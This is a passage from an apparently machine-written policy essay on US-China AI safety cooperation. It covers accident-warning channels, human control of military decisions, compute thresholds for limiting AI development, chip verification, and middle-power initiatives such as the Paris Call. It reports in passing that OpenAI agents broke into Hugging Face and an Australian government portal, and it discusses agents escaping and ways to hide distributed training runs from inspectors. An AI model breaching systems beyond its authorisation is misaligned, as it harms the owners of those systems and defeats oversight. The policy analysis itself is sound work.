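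A government might also use the other's report as propaganda or as an excuse for sanctions. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks, although OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Chinese officials may expect him to use any report from Beijing as further proof that Chinese models are to blame. The two governments could reduce this fear by agreeing that a report is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish it without the other's consent.

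The sender could misuse the channel too, by disguising an attack as an accident. Suppose China detects an intrusion and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the United States would report 90% of real accidents, but would also claim an accident in 40% of attacks, a report raises the probability of an accident to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69%.

That may not be enough to stop a general from retaliating. If the report had to include records that China could compare with its own, and this reduced false claims to 10% of attacks, the probability would rise to 90%. The channel would require only enough evidence to check a particular report, not general trust between the two governments.

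### Keeping a human involved

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement doesn't make clear which military decisions would require a human. A rule about "any military decisions" would require one even when software chose the route for a supply truck. If the rule covered only "major military actions", software might carry out a small strike by itself, which could start a larger war.

The word "involved" is just as vague. An officer who has to approve 600 targets in ten hours would be involved in every decision but, with one minute for each, might have no time to question the machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. American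 and Chinese officers could work on such scenarios together without revealing how their weapons work.

Compliance is hard to verify because a satellite photograph of a missile cannot show whether a person or a program chose its target. Verification matters less for nuclear weapons, since both leaders have a selfish reason to comply. A president who lets software decide on a launch gives up the most important power of the office. But the 2024 understanding covers only the final decision, so a leader could comply and still decide to launch because of a false alarm from an AI system.

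Conventional forces have a stronger reason to take humans out of decisions, because people slow them down. Liao says that China's military has sought AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. According to Frudd, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones. It is impossible to tell from Bessent's wording whether either country's programme breaks the promise he described.

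Each government could clarify its promise through its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American military, but Congress has not passed them. If both countries published their rules on which decisions require a human, each could at least compare the other's stated policy with its exercises and weapons.

### Should they start without everyone else?

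McGuire doubts that China wants to reduce shared risks. After the May summit, he said the earlier dialogue had shown that Chinese officials were more interested in catching up with the United States. By September, he thought the modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, though he still valued talks as a way to build confidence.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Warnings suit this kind of cooperation because a country can fear an accidental war and still want to win the technological race. If China never used the warning channel, the United States would lose little beyond the cost of a small office.

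Another difficulty is that Trump said after the Washington summit that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is a good reason not to share models or detailed tests, but a warning that an agent has escaped reveals little about how to build one. Bessent has also argued that human involvement in military operations has nothing to do with competition.

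But Bessent also told CNBC in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If American interest in the talks depends on being ahead, it could disappear if the United States loses its lead, although the danger of a misread accident would be at least as great. This is a reason to set up the channel now, with written rules, so that it depends less on the current leaders' opinions.

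States outside the US-China channel have the strongest complaint. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal, but the published agreement does not require the United States to warn Australia about the next such breach. Carney told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance on AI was an "enormous risk", Daily Sabah reported. China says it wants the UN to have the central role but also calls its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

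The two powers could address much of this complaint without admitting more members. Each could promise to warn any country whose systems its companies' agents had entered, using the same short message and duty officers. They could also publish a yearly summary of past incidents without the sensitive details. Australia would then get the warning it needs. It would still have no say in what counts as an incident, so middle powers have good reason to develop their own common definition.

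More immediately, the AI talks could fail along with the trade talks. China's commerce ministry places the dialogue within the trade consultation mechanism, and the current trade truce runs only until January 2027. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, China threatened to retaliate against new American chip controls. If either side suspended all contact under the trade mechanism, it might also cut off the people who are supposed to pass on warnings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could move the channel to a permanent office that stays open during trade disputes.

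## Which states would a limit on AI development need?

The United States and China can warn each other of accidents without anyone else, but they could not limit AI development for long by themselves. One capable state outside the agreement can defeat it by building a forbidden system. Its leaders may do so because they think the danger is exaggerated, even if they are not hostile to the members.

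If the United States alone stopped the most advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt such development, published the paper in November 2025. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the November 2025 frontier, and nobody knows how far that frontier was from a system that could threaten everyone.

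A two-year delay may be worth having if the aim is to slow a race and give safety researchers more time. MIRI wants a halt that it thinks may have to last for decades, because it fears superintelligence in the older sense of AI far more capable than people at every mental task. A government that shares this fear needs an agreement that includes every state able to build such a system.

### How much of the world's compute is enough?

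Suppose governments want to prevent any training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would be dangerous. The largest AI data centre in the world had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled about every seven months since.

The world had about 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The share needed for the forbidden run is

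100,000 / 17,000,000 ≈ 0.6%.

A coalition with 90% of the world's compute would leave 1.7 million H100-equivalents outside, enough for seventeen such runs at once. The coalition might still succeed if those chips were thinly spread. Twenty outsiders with equal shares would have 85,000 each, too few for a run, though any two could do one together. But an outsider with a third of the remaining chips could do five runs by itself. To rule out the forbidden run however the remaining chips are distributed, the coalition would need more than 99.4% of the world's compute.

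An agreement between only the United States and China falls far short of that. Applying Epoch AI's estimates of their shares (72% and about 10%) to the same total leaves about 3 million H100-equivalents in other countries, enough for thirty forbidden runs. American companies own some of these chips, and the US government could order them to comply, so the real gap is smaller, but it would still be large enough to matter.

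The world's total stock of AI chips is uncertain, but this hardly affects the share that the forbidden run needs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The run's 100,000 chips are 0.5% of the first figure and 0.6% of the second. Growth matters more, because the stock roughly tripled in 2025, and if it triples again, 100,000 chips will be only 0.2% of the total. A coalition could then keep its share constant while the number of chips outside it tripled. MIRI therefore argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share.

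Promises from the leading developers would not close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, serve cloud customers or run smaller models. Its owners could switch some of it to training if the price were high enough.

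### A list that grows every year

The number of chips needed for a given result also falls as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year, and an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The price of running a finished model is also falling, but that is a separate trend.

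To see how this changes the list of necessary states, suppose that the 3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China are distributed so that each state has half as many as the one above it. This distribution is invented, but real stocks are also very unequal. The largest state then has 1.5 million, the next 750,000, and so on, so four of these states have at least 100,000 at first.

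| Yearly fall in the compute needed | H100-equivalents needed after one year | After two years | Capable states after two years, besides the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50,000 | 25,000 | 6 |
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Fiftyfold | 2,000 | 40 | 16 |

The table assumes that nobody buys more chips, but most states are buying them, so the list would grow faster than the table shows. Saudi Arabia's Humain, for example, plans to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. That is too few for the original run but probably enough after one year of tenfold progress.

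MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a level of capability that models have already reached, and estimates that this amount halves every two months. The figure depends partly on how the researcher chose to weight different levels of capability.

There are two reasons to think small outsiders would gain less than these numbers suggest. First, some of the measured progress comes from distillation, which requires a stronger model to copy, and an outsider would have none if nobody had built the forbidden system. Second, some innovations help most in very large runs, so a state with few chips would miss part of the gain. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run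 30 times larger.

A limit on AI development concerns a fixed level of danger, and the cost of reaching that level can fall even as the most advanced training runs become more expensive. More states could therefore come to afford it, even if frontier AI soon becomes too expensive for all but a few, as people sometimes argue. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge expected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and he may well be right.

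Most proposals set the ceiling far below 100,000 chips. They usually define it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposed thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then need about 2,900 chips, and one of 10²⁴ would need about 290. A single chip could reach the lowest threshold, 10²¹ FLOP, in a month.

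MIRI would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 290 H100s, enough for a run of that size, would cost about $9 million, which almost any government could afford. The ban would therefore work only if nearly every state either joined or could not obtain the chips. A lower threshold gives a wider margin of safety but requires more partners.

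### Who joins first, and what happens to the rest?

Proposals for a limit differ most in whether China is a founding member or joins later. MIRI's draft begins with the United States and China. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) begins with the United States and its allies, and borrows from the treaty and inspection agency that restrain the spread of nuclear weapons. The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* relies on the network of AI safety institutes.

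| Proposal | Who has to join first | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | In practice, states with institutes able to audit developers | Its developers remain outside the audits, and the institutes cannot pause their work |
| Allied group (Belfield) | The United States and its allies; agreements with adversaries come last | It may not import the most advanced chips |
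| US-China core (MIRI) | The United States and China, with the states that control chip production | It loses access to chips and chip-making equipment, then faces sanctions and, in the last resort, sabotage |

The conditional treaty is the least restrictive for developers. Projects above a compute threshold could continue if they passed audits of the model and of the company's security and management. The institutes could pause a project only if they judged the risk unacceptable. The United States and China should find this treaty easier to sign than a ban, because neither would have to give up a project that the auditors considered safe.

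But the institutes would need powers that most of them lack, and a science of evaluation that does not yet exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* acknowledges that Britain's institute has said tests cannot certify a system as safe. The American and Chinese governments would also have to let foreign auditors stop their leading companies on the basis of those tests. Institutes from friendly countries have disagreed about whether a chatbot's answer was acceptable, so a decision to halt a project worth billions would be very hard to defend.

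Belfield proposes building the arrangement in stages. Each state would first regulate large training runs at home. An international agency, growing out of the network of safety institutes, would then check those national rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies might eventually conduct frontier training together in a joint project with companies.

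He argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear supplies. Each type of equipment and material on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. His approach also lets the United States begin without waiting for China. But when he wrote, American rules still required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump has since revoked the order behind those rules, so the United States would have to rebuild the first stage before it could ask other states to meet the same standard.

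China cannot be the last to join an agreement to limit AI development. The allied group would be good at keeping chips from small outsiders but poor at restraining China, which makes some of its own. Beijing would probably see a joint American-led project as an attempt to win the race, and it would have little reason to stop its own work while the allies continued theirs.

MIRI proposes an executive council on which the United States and China would have equal places, and which could later admit other states with power over AI development. The council would be small so that its members could change the rules quickly. This arrangement would suit China better than certification by American allies. Middle powers would have more reason to object to it, since two governments would at first decide what everyone else could build.

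The draft would make companies move their chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else, and on the assumption above, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also bans some research into better algorithms, because such research would keep reducing the number of chips needed.

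In a separate essay on states that stay outside, MIRI describes what they would gain by joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help pay for monitoring. The cost of monitoring matters most to small states, which have little intelligence infrastructure. If the United States and China paid most of it at the start, later members could join more cheaply.

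States outside the coalition would lose access to chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The import ban would protect companies inside the coalition from competitors that save money by ignoring the rules. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad, because a few experienced researchers could greatly strengthen a foreign project. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member that left would have a year to help neutralise its large clusters, and would face the same measures if it then moved towards superintelligence.

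MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments deal with states that pursue forbidden weapons. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Unlike the nuclear treaty, a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one such failure, as MIRI itself emphasises. Sabotage could also start a war, particularly if the target had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

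These threats are most credible against a state that depends on imported chips and on trade with both great powers. They would have much less force against the United States or China, so each has to want the agreement for its own reasons.

### Which states does verification need?

Members can enforce a ceiling only if they know where the chips are and how they are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares ways to find this out. Each method needs help from different states.

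| Method | What it can show | States whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Where each chip goes | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; China for Huawei's chips |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Every state that hosts a large stock |
| Location signals from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | States whose companies design and make chips |
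| Checking the chips' work | Whether they are doing a large training run | Host states, and the governments of the companies using the chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and banned research | States where the specialists live and work |

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because secret data centres may be hard to find and the chip supply chain is narrow. The most important partners for this are Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The Netherlands would have to keep lithography machines away from unmonitored factories.

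The short list of states that a limit would need is getting longer. TSMC is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so inspectors would eventually need access there too. Huawei's chips, which made up about 6% of AI chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain that only the Chinese government could open to inspection.

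Tracking new chips does nothing about those already sold. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips already smuggled into China amount to more than six times the hypothetical threshold. Old chips wear out, and companies typically stop using them for the largest models about four years after release. But a chip too slow for next year's frontier models could still contribute to a training run that needs less computation because algorithms have improved.

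To find existing chips, governments would have to combine company declarations, intelligence and visits to data centres. Inspectors could start soon with methods that need no new technology, such as counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, but every important host state would have to admit them. A chip that reported its own location would reduce the need for visits, as long as its owner could not extract the secret key it uses to identify itself.

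Small data centres also matter, because companies can spread one training run across several sites. A hundred thousand chips could be split among twenty centres of 5,000, each in a different country, and each host country might notice nothing unusual. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions but would be very inefficient as part of a larger training run.

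Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them. A data centre could keep a record of all its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample on computers that both sides trusted, but no such computers exist yet and they would be difficult to build. A secure processor attached to each chip might do some of the checking without revealing the owner's secrets. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Most of the other methods also need years of research, so governments that might want a limit in 2029 have reason to pay for this work now.

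A limit on AI development needs fewer governments to cooperate if AI chips are in fewer countries. Export controls can therefore make verification easier by keeping chips out of new countries. If the planned campus in Abu Dhabi reaches its full size, the United Arab Emirates will become a necessary party to any limit. An American government that approves such a project is also, perhaps unintentionally, increasing the number of states a future agreement would need.

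### Where did governments and developers stand in late 2026?

In September, Trump spoke of leaving AI "exactly where it is," which would mean a freeze if taken literally. But neither of his two summits with Xi that autumn produced a published limit on AI development.

The Carolina Principles, which both countries endorsed, run counter to a freeze, and Britain's planned standards would be voluntary. The UN institution that Finland and Norway proposed is the closest to a body that could administer a limit, but its early supporters included neither of the two states that any limit would need first.

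MIRI does not claim to have the support of either the US or the Chinese government. The July 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* still acknowledged that the political will did not exist. MIRI proposes to reach a full halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US-China dialogue could become such a first stage, but only if both governments agree to exchange information about chips and large training runs.

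Among developers, Amodei has suggested to the UN that states begin with narrow promises, which would fall well short of a ceiling. Meanwhile, the largest companies were expanding quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by the end of the year.

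These investments do not show what the companies would accept under a binding agreement. A developer that believes everyone should slow down may still expand, because it would lose customers to competitors if it stopped alone. MIRI quotes Elon Musk as saying that he joined the race partly because it would happen without him. But companies that have committed billions to new data centres, and their investors, will have more to lose from a limit.

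### Would rivals comply?

Many people reject a limit because they expect rivals to cheat. They think a side that stopped would discover the other's secret development only after losing its lead. David Sacks makes a version of this argument when he complains that Washington can neither trust Beijing nor verify its promises. Chinese officials could say much the same about the United States.

Supporters reply that an agreement does not have to rely on trust. MIRI expects each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, so it rejects a system based on voluntary declarations. Both governments could use their own intelligence services as well as the joint inspectors. Under the draft, members could demand an inspection within 24 hours if they had credible evidence of a violation.

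China would have a harder job checking compliance than the United States, even though American politicians worry most about Chinese cheating. On the figures above, the United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents, so 100,000 hidden chips would be 0.8% of its stock. China has about 1.7 million, so the same number would be nearly 6%. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of American chips, while American inspectors could miss one Chinese chip in twenty and still rule out the forbidden run. China's job would remain harder at least until better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for that run.

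Self-interest is another reason to comply. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, a government gains nothing by building it first. This argument persuades only leaders who accept the premise. MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Scher and Thiergart mention that the United States could, for a time, regulate frontier AI at home without China's agreement if it kept its lead through strict export controls and excellent security. That would appeal to Washington, but a lead of about six months leaves little time, and the scale of smuggling suggests that export controls on chips are porous. This approach would also give other states no assurance about what the United States was building.

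If a member decides to break the agreement openly, verification cannot stop it, and the others have only until it finishes the forbidden system to respond. MIRI estimates that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips remain in monitored data centres, a government could expel the inspectors and start training almost at once. MIRI still prefers to keep the chips, because people could then go on using the AI they already have, and because it thinks few governments would sign an agreement that took it away.

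## What can other states bring or block?

Some states outside the United States and China could decide whether a limit on AI development works, because they supply the machines used to make AI chips, supply the memory those chips need, or host data centres. Most governments control none of these. Middle powers can bargain with what they have, while states with little AI industry depend mainly on their votes, their local knowledge and the fairness of their case.

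### What middle powers can bargain with

A middle power may have a chokepoint, a large market, a strong testing institute or the trust of governments that distrust each other.

Control of a supply chokepoint gives a state a lot of leverage, but that leverage is hard to use. If the Dutch government stopped exports of lithography machines to win a place in the negotiations, it would hurt ASML first and give every customer a reason to fund a replacement. A threat to stop exports is more believable when it supports a rule that most buyers already accept, such as a ban on supplying chip factories that refuse inspection.

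A state with a large market can gain influence without making threats, as the EU has with its rules for AI developers, but few other middle powers have enough customers to do this alone.

Britain relies on its testing institute for leverage, which works only if other countries would miss the institute's expertise. A British technology secretary, quoted in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, argued that a country gains leverage by becoming a "keystone" of the world's AI system, a partner that others cannot do without. But for several weeks in autumn 2026, the United States went without the institute's help, having told American companies to withhold new models from it.

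A state can also bring trust, though this is harder to measure and easier to lose. On 22 September Britain announced its plans for AI in the G20 and an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The partnership may help Britain get a hearing in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to doubt that Britain would be a neutral host. Singapore may be better placed to host because it has already worked with Chinese testers.

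### The Paris Call

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two meetings in September and October 2026 to persuade the G7 to set up a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), the United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France planned to try again in December.

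On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, obtained a looser text from a different group. The signatories in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), taken from the Canadian prime minister's office, are:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
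- four research and civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list does not. Libnanews (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and supported more exchanges on risk, but stressed that states might monitor models in different ways.

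The table summarises the commitments as ABC Color reports them.

| Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; a public collection of test results that are not sensitive; better early warning of serious incidents |
| Developers | To publish what their models can do and their known risks; to let qualified outsiders test them; to have a way of shutting them down; to strengthen internal oversight |
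| Governments | To open confidential channels for whistleblowers; to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that such promises never work without regulators to follow them up.

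France, Finland and the Netherlands belong to the EU, whose AI Office can already fine developers. If a company signs an agreement in Paris and then refuses independent testing, the AI Office might use that refusal against it. Canada, Norway and Bahrain would have to pass their own laws or rely on companies' concern for their reputations.

The companies' signatures may be worth more than the governments'. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised outside testing although the US government has not signed. It could still tell them to withhold a model from foreign testers, as it did with Britain, but it has little reason to object to a shutdown mechanism or a public list of known risks.

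Bessent joined the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. The White House's objections to the French plan for the G7 are the best guide to why, since the two texts cover largely the same topics. China did not sign either, and ABC Color lists no Chinese official among the participants. China dislikes closed groups, so it is unlikely to sign a text that others drafted without it, even though anyone may still sign.

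### The Manchester Compact

Britain took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign, and is preparing its own agreement. At the UN in September, Burnham promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during Britain's G20 presidency, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. G20 leaders are due to agree it at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four principles.

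1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Almost any government could accept these as they stand. The second and third would become demanding only if the Compact defined an incident or gave the experts a right of access. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles still need a lot of work, according to the Greek site Enikos, which summarises a Politico analysis.

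One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that Britain needs something like a "coalition of the willing", the name for the group of states that support Ukraine. Another said success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. Some in the government envision Britain first seeking agreement on technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and only later a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

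The timetable is slow for a problem that Burnham calls urgent. He told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. But Politico expected no separate session on technology at the Miami summit in December 2026, and a former British G20 negotiator said officials would settle the outline of an agreement at meetings running until March.

Burnham compares his plan with Britain's leadership of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. The large economies were all losing money then and wanted each other's help, whereas the American government believes it is winning on AI.

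A coalition of the willing can leave out any state that objects, whereas the G20 normally seeks a text that every member accepts. But at the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other members adopted a declaration even though the United States boycotted the summit and Argentina left the talks just before the end (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). The White House accused South Africa of turning its G20 presidency into a weapon.

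Britain is less likely to take that risk. The Armenian site Mitk cites a person familiar with the government's thinking as saying that it wants cooperation but fears that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could. Britain could therefore lose the partners it would need for a coalition without the United States if it waits for Washington.

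Trump has not accepted the idea of global safeguards. On the day Burnham announced his G20 plans, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He said this two months before Burnham set out the four principles, so he was not responding to them. His government has also used the G20 for its own Carolina Principles, so it may object less to the forum than to new regulators.

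China endorsed the Carolina Principles too, and its leaders have called for human control of AI, which is Burnham's first principle. Burnham very much wants Xi to come to Manchester, according to Інше ТВ's *Британія не буде запрошувати Путіна на на G20* (2026), a summary of his interview with The Economist. He will not invite Vladimir Putin, so lower-ranking officials would represent Russia. But one of Burnham's MPs told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Neither government can give a firm answer until Britain publishes a draft.

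*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 never discussed AI in the language of race or rivalry, even during a pandemic and a war. This is somewhat encouraging, but officials who need everyone's agreement usually leave out whatever members dispute, so the documents are weak evidence of how those members would treat a real constraint.

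India could be a more useful ally than the documents suggest. At Johannesburg, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI that would ensure effective human oversight and ban the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. His proposal overlaps with the first and last of Burnham's principles. A joint British and Indian draft would be harder to dismiss as a project of rich Western countries.

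### Could middle powers build their own frontier model?

States with their own frontier model could test one without asking permission, and the two leading powers would have more reason to listen to them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, published by an Oxford research group in November 2025) argues that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", could build such a model together. It cites joint ventures such as Airbus and the particle physics laboratory CERN.

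Their economic argument is that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. If ten states shared a training run of $6.6 billion, each would pay $660 million and all could use the result. The blueprint projects these costs for the leading developers:

| Year | Largest training run | Largest computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
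| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections multiply the 2025 cost of a training run by 2.4 each year and the cost of a cluster by 1.9, following past trends. They cover one run or one cluster, while a developer goes through many experiments and failed attempts for each model it releases. The blueprint notes that Amodei had expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

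The EU had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories", large public data centres with at least 100,000 specialised chips each, due by 2027. This seemed a plausible basis for a frontier project in 2025, but it looks much weaker now that OpenAI has a $50 billion compute budget for 2026, roughly twice the European total. The comparison exaggerates the gap in training, because some of OpenAI's money pays for answering users' questions, but it also leaves out the other American developers.

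The size of the largest data centre gives another test. If the record has kept doubling every seven months from the 100,000 H100-equivalents of September 2024, the largest site would have

100,000 × 2^(27/7) ≈ 1.4 million

in December 2026 and about 4.7 million a year later. If each European chip were worth 2.5 H100s, 500,000 of them would equal 1.25 million. All five gigafactories together would then be slightly smaller than the largest single site today, and about a quarter of its successor's size by the time they were due to open.

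In October 2025, the United States already had nearly 14 times as much computing power in known clusters as the other six G7 countries combined. The blueprint counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 79,000 in those six countries and 231,000 in China. These clusters hold less than a tenth of the world's chips, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. It has probably grown, since the American share of newly supplied compute rose again in the first half of 2026.

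Other states may have less talent to offer than citation counts suggest. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but this includes anyone born abroad who has spent a career in California. The figure shows how many people a joint project might invite, but gives little indication of how many would come. Citations also favour older researchers, who may not be the ones who train today's largest models.

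Abecassis and colleagues reply that a joint project need not match American spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending much less. Falling training costs support this argument up to a point. If costs fall tenfold in a year, a model that cost $480 million to train in 2025 could cost about $48 million in 2026, which ten middle powers could easily afford. But the leaders also benefit from better methods and apply them to far more chips, so the partners would probably end up with a good model some way behind the best.

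Other states could also download an open-weight model. Developers, many of them Chinese, already give away models that are months behind the frontier. The blueprint objects that governments will stop such releases once the models become dangerous enough, and that no country should build its defences on technology that others can withdraw. The second objection is stronger because, although a downloaded model keeps working, its successor may never be released. A country might reasonably pay for a slightly worse model that it controls, but this would secure its supply while giving it only a little influence over what OpenAI or DeepSeek does next.

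The project would also depend on American hardware, according to a note in the blueprint itself. The United States could use its chip controls to slow or stop a project it disliked. A partnership that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could respond with its own chokepoints, but its members have those whether or not they build a model.

A new frontier developer could make safety agreements harder to reach, since it would add a competitor to the race and another party that any limit had to include. Abecassis and colleagues hope for the opposite effect, because they expect a publicly accountable project to attract researchers who are uneasy about secretive companies, which might push those companies to behave better. That could happen if the project were close to the frontier, but a project far behind would put little pressure on them.

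Governments that want influence over safety would do better to spend the money on testing than on trying to build a frontier model. The $480 million for one large training run in 2025 would pay for the British institute for about six years. Several governments could build a joint institute on that scale, with its own computers and enough specialists to examine any open model within days. Abecassis and colleagues themselves say the investment would have uses even if the project never reached the frontier.

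Governments are so far mostly paying for national projects. Canada announced $1.6 billion for the domestic developer Cohere. Even if that sum were in US dollars, it would cover less than a third of the cost of the blueprint's leading cluster for 2026. Canada is also investing $150 million in work on safer AI by Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the blueprint, according to Karadeglija. In early December, Macron called for faster European investment to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

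### States with little AI industry

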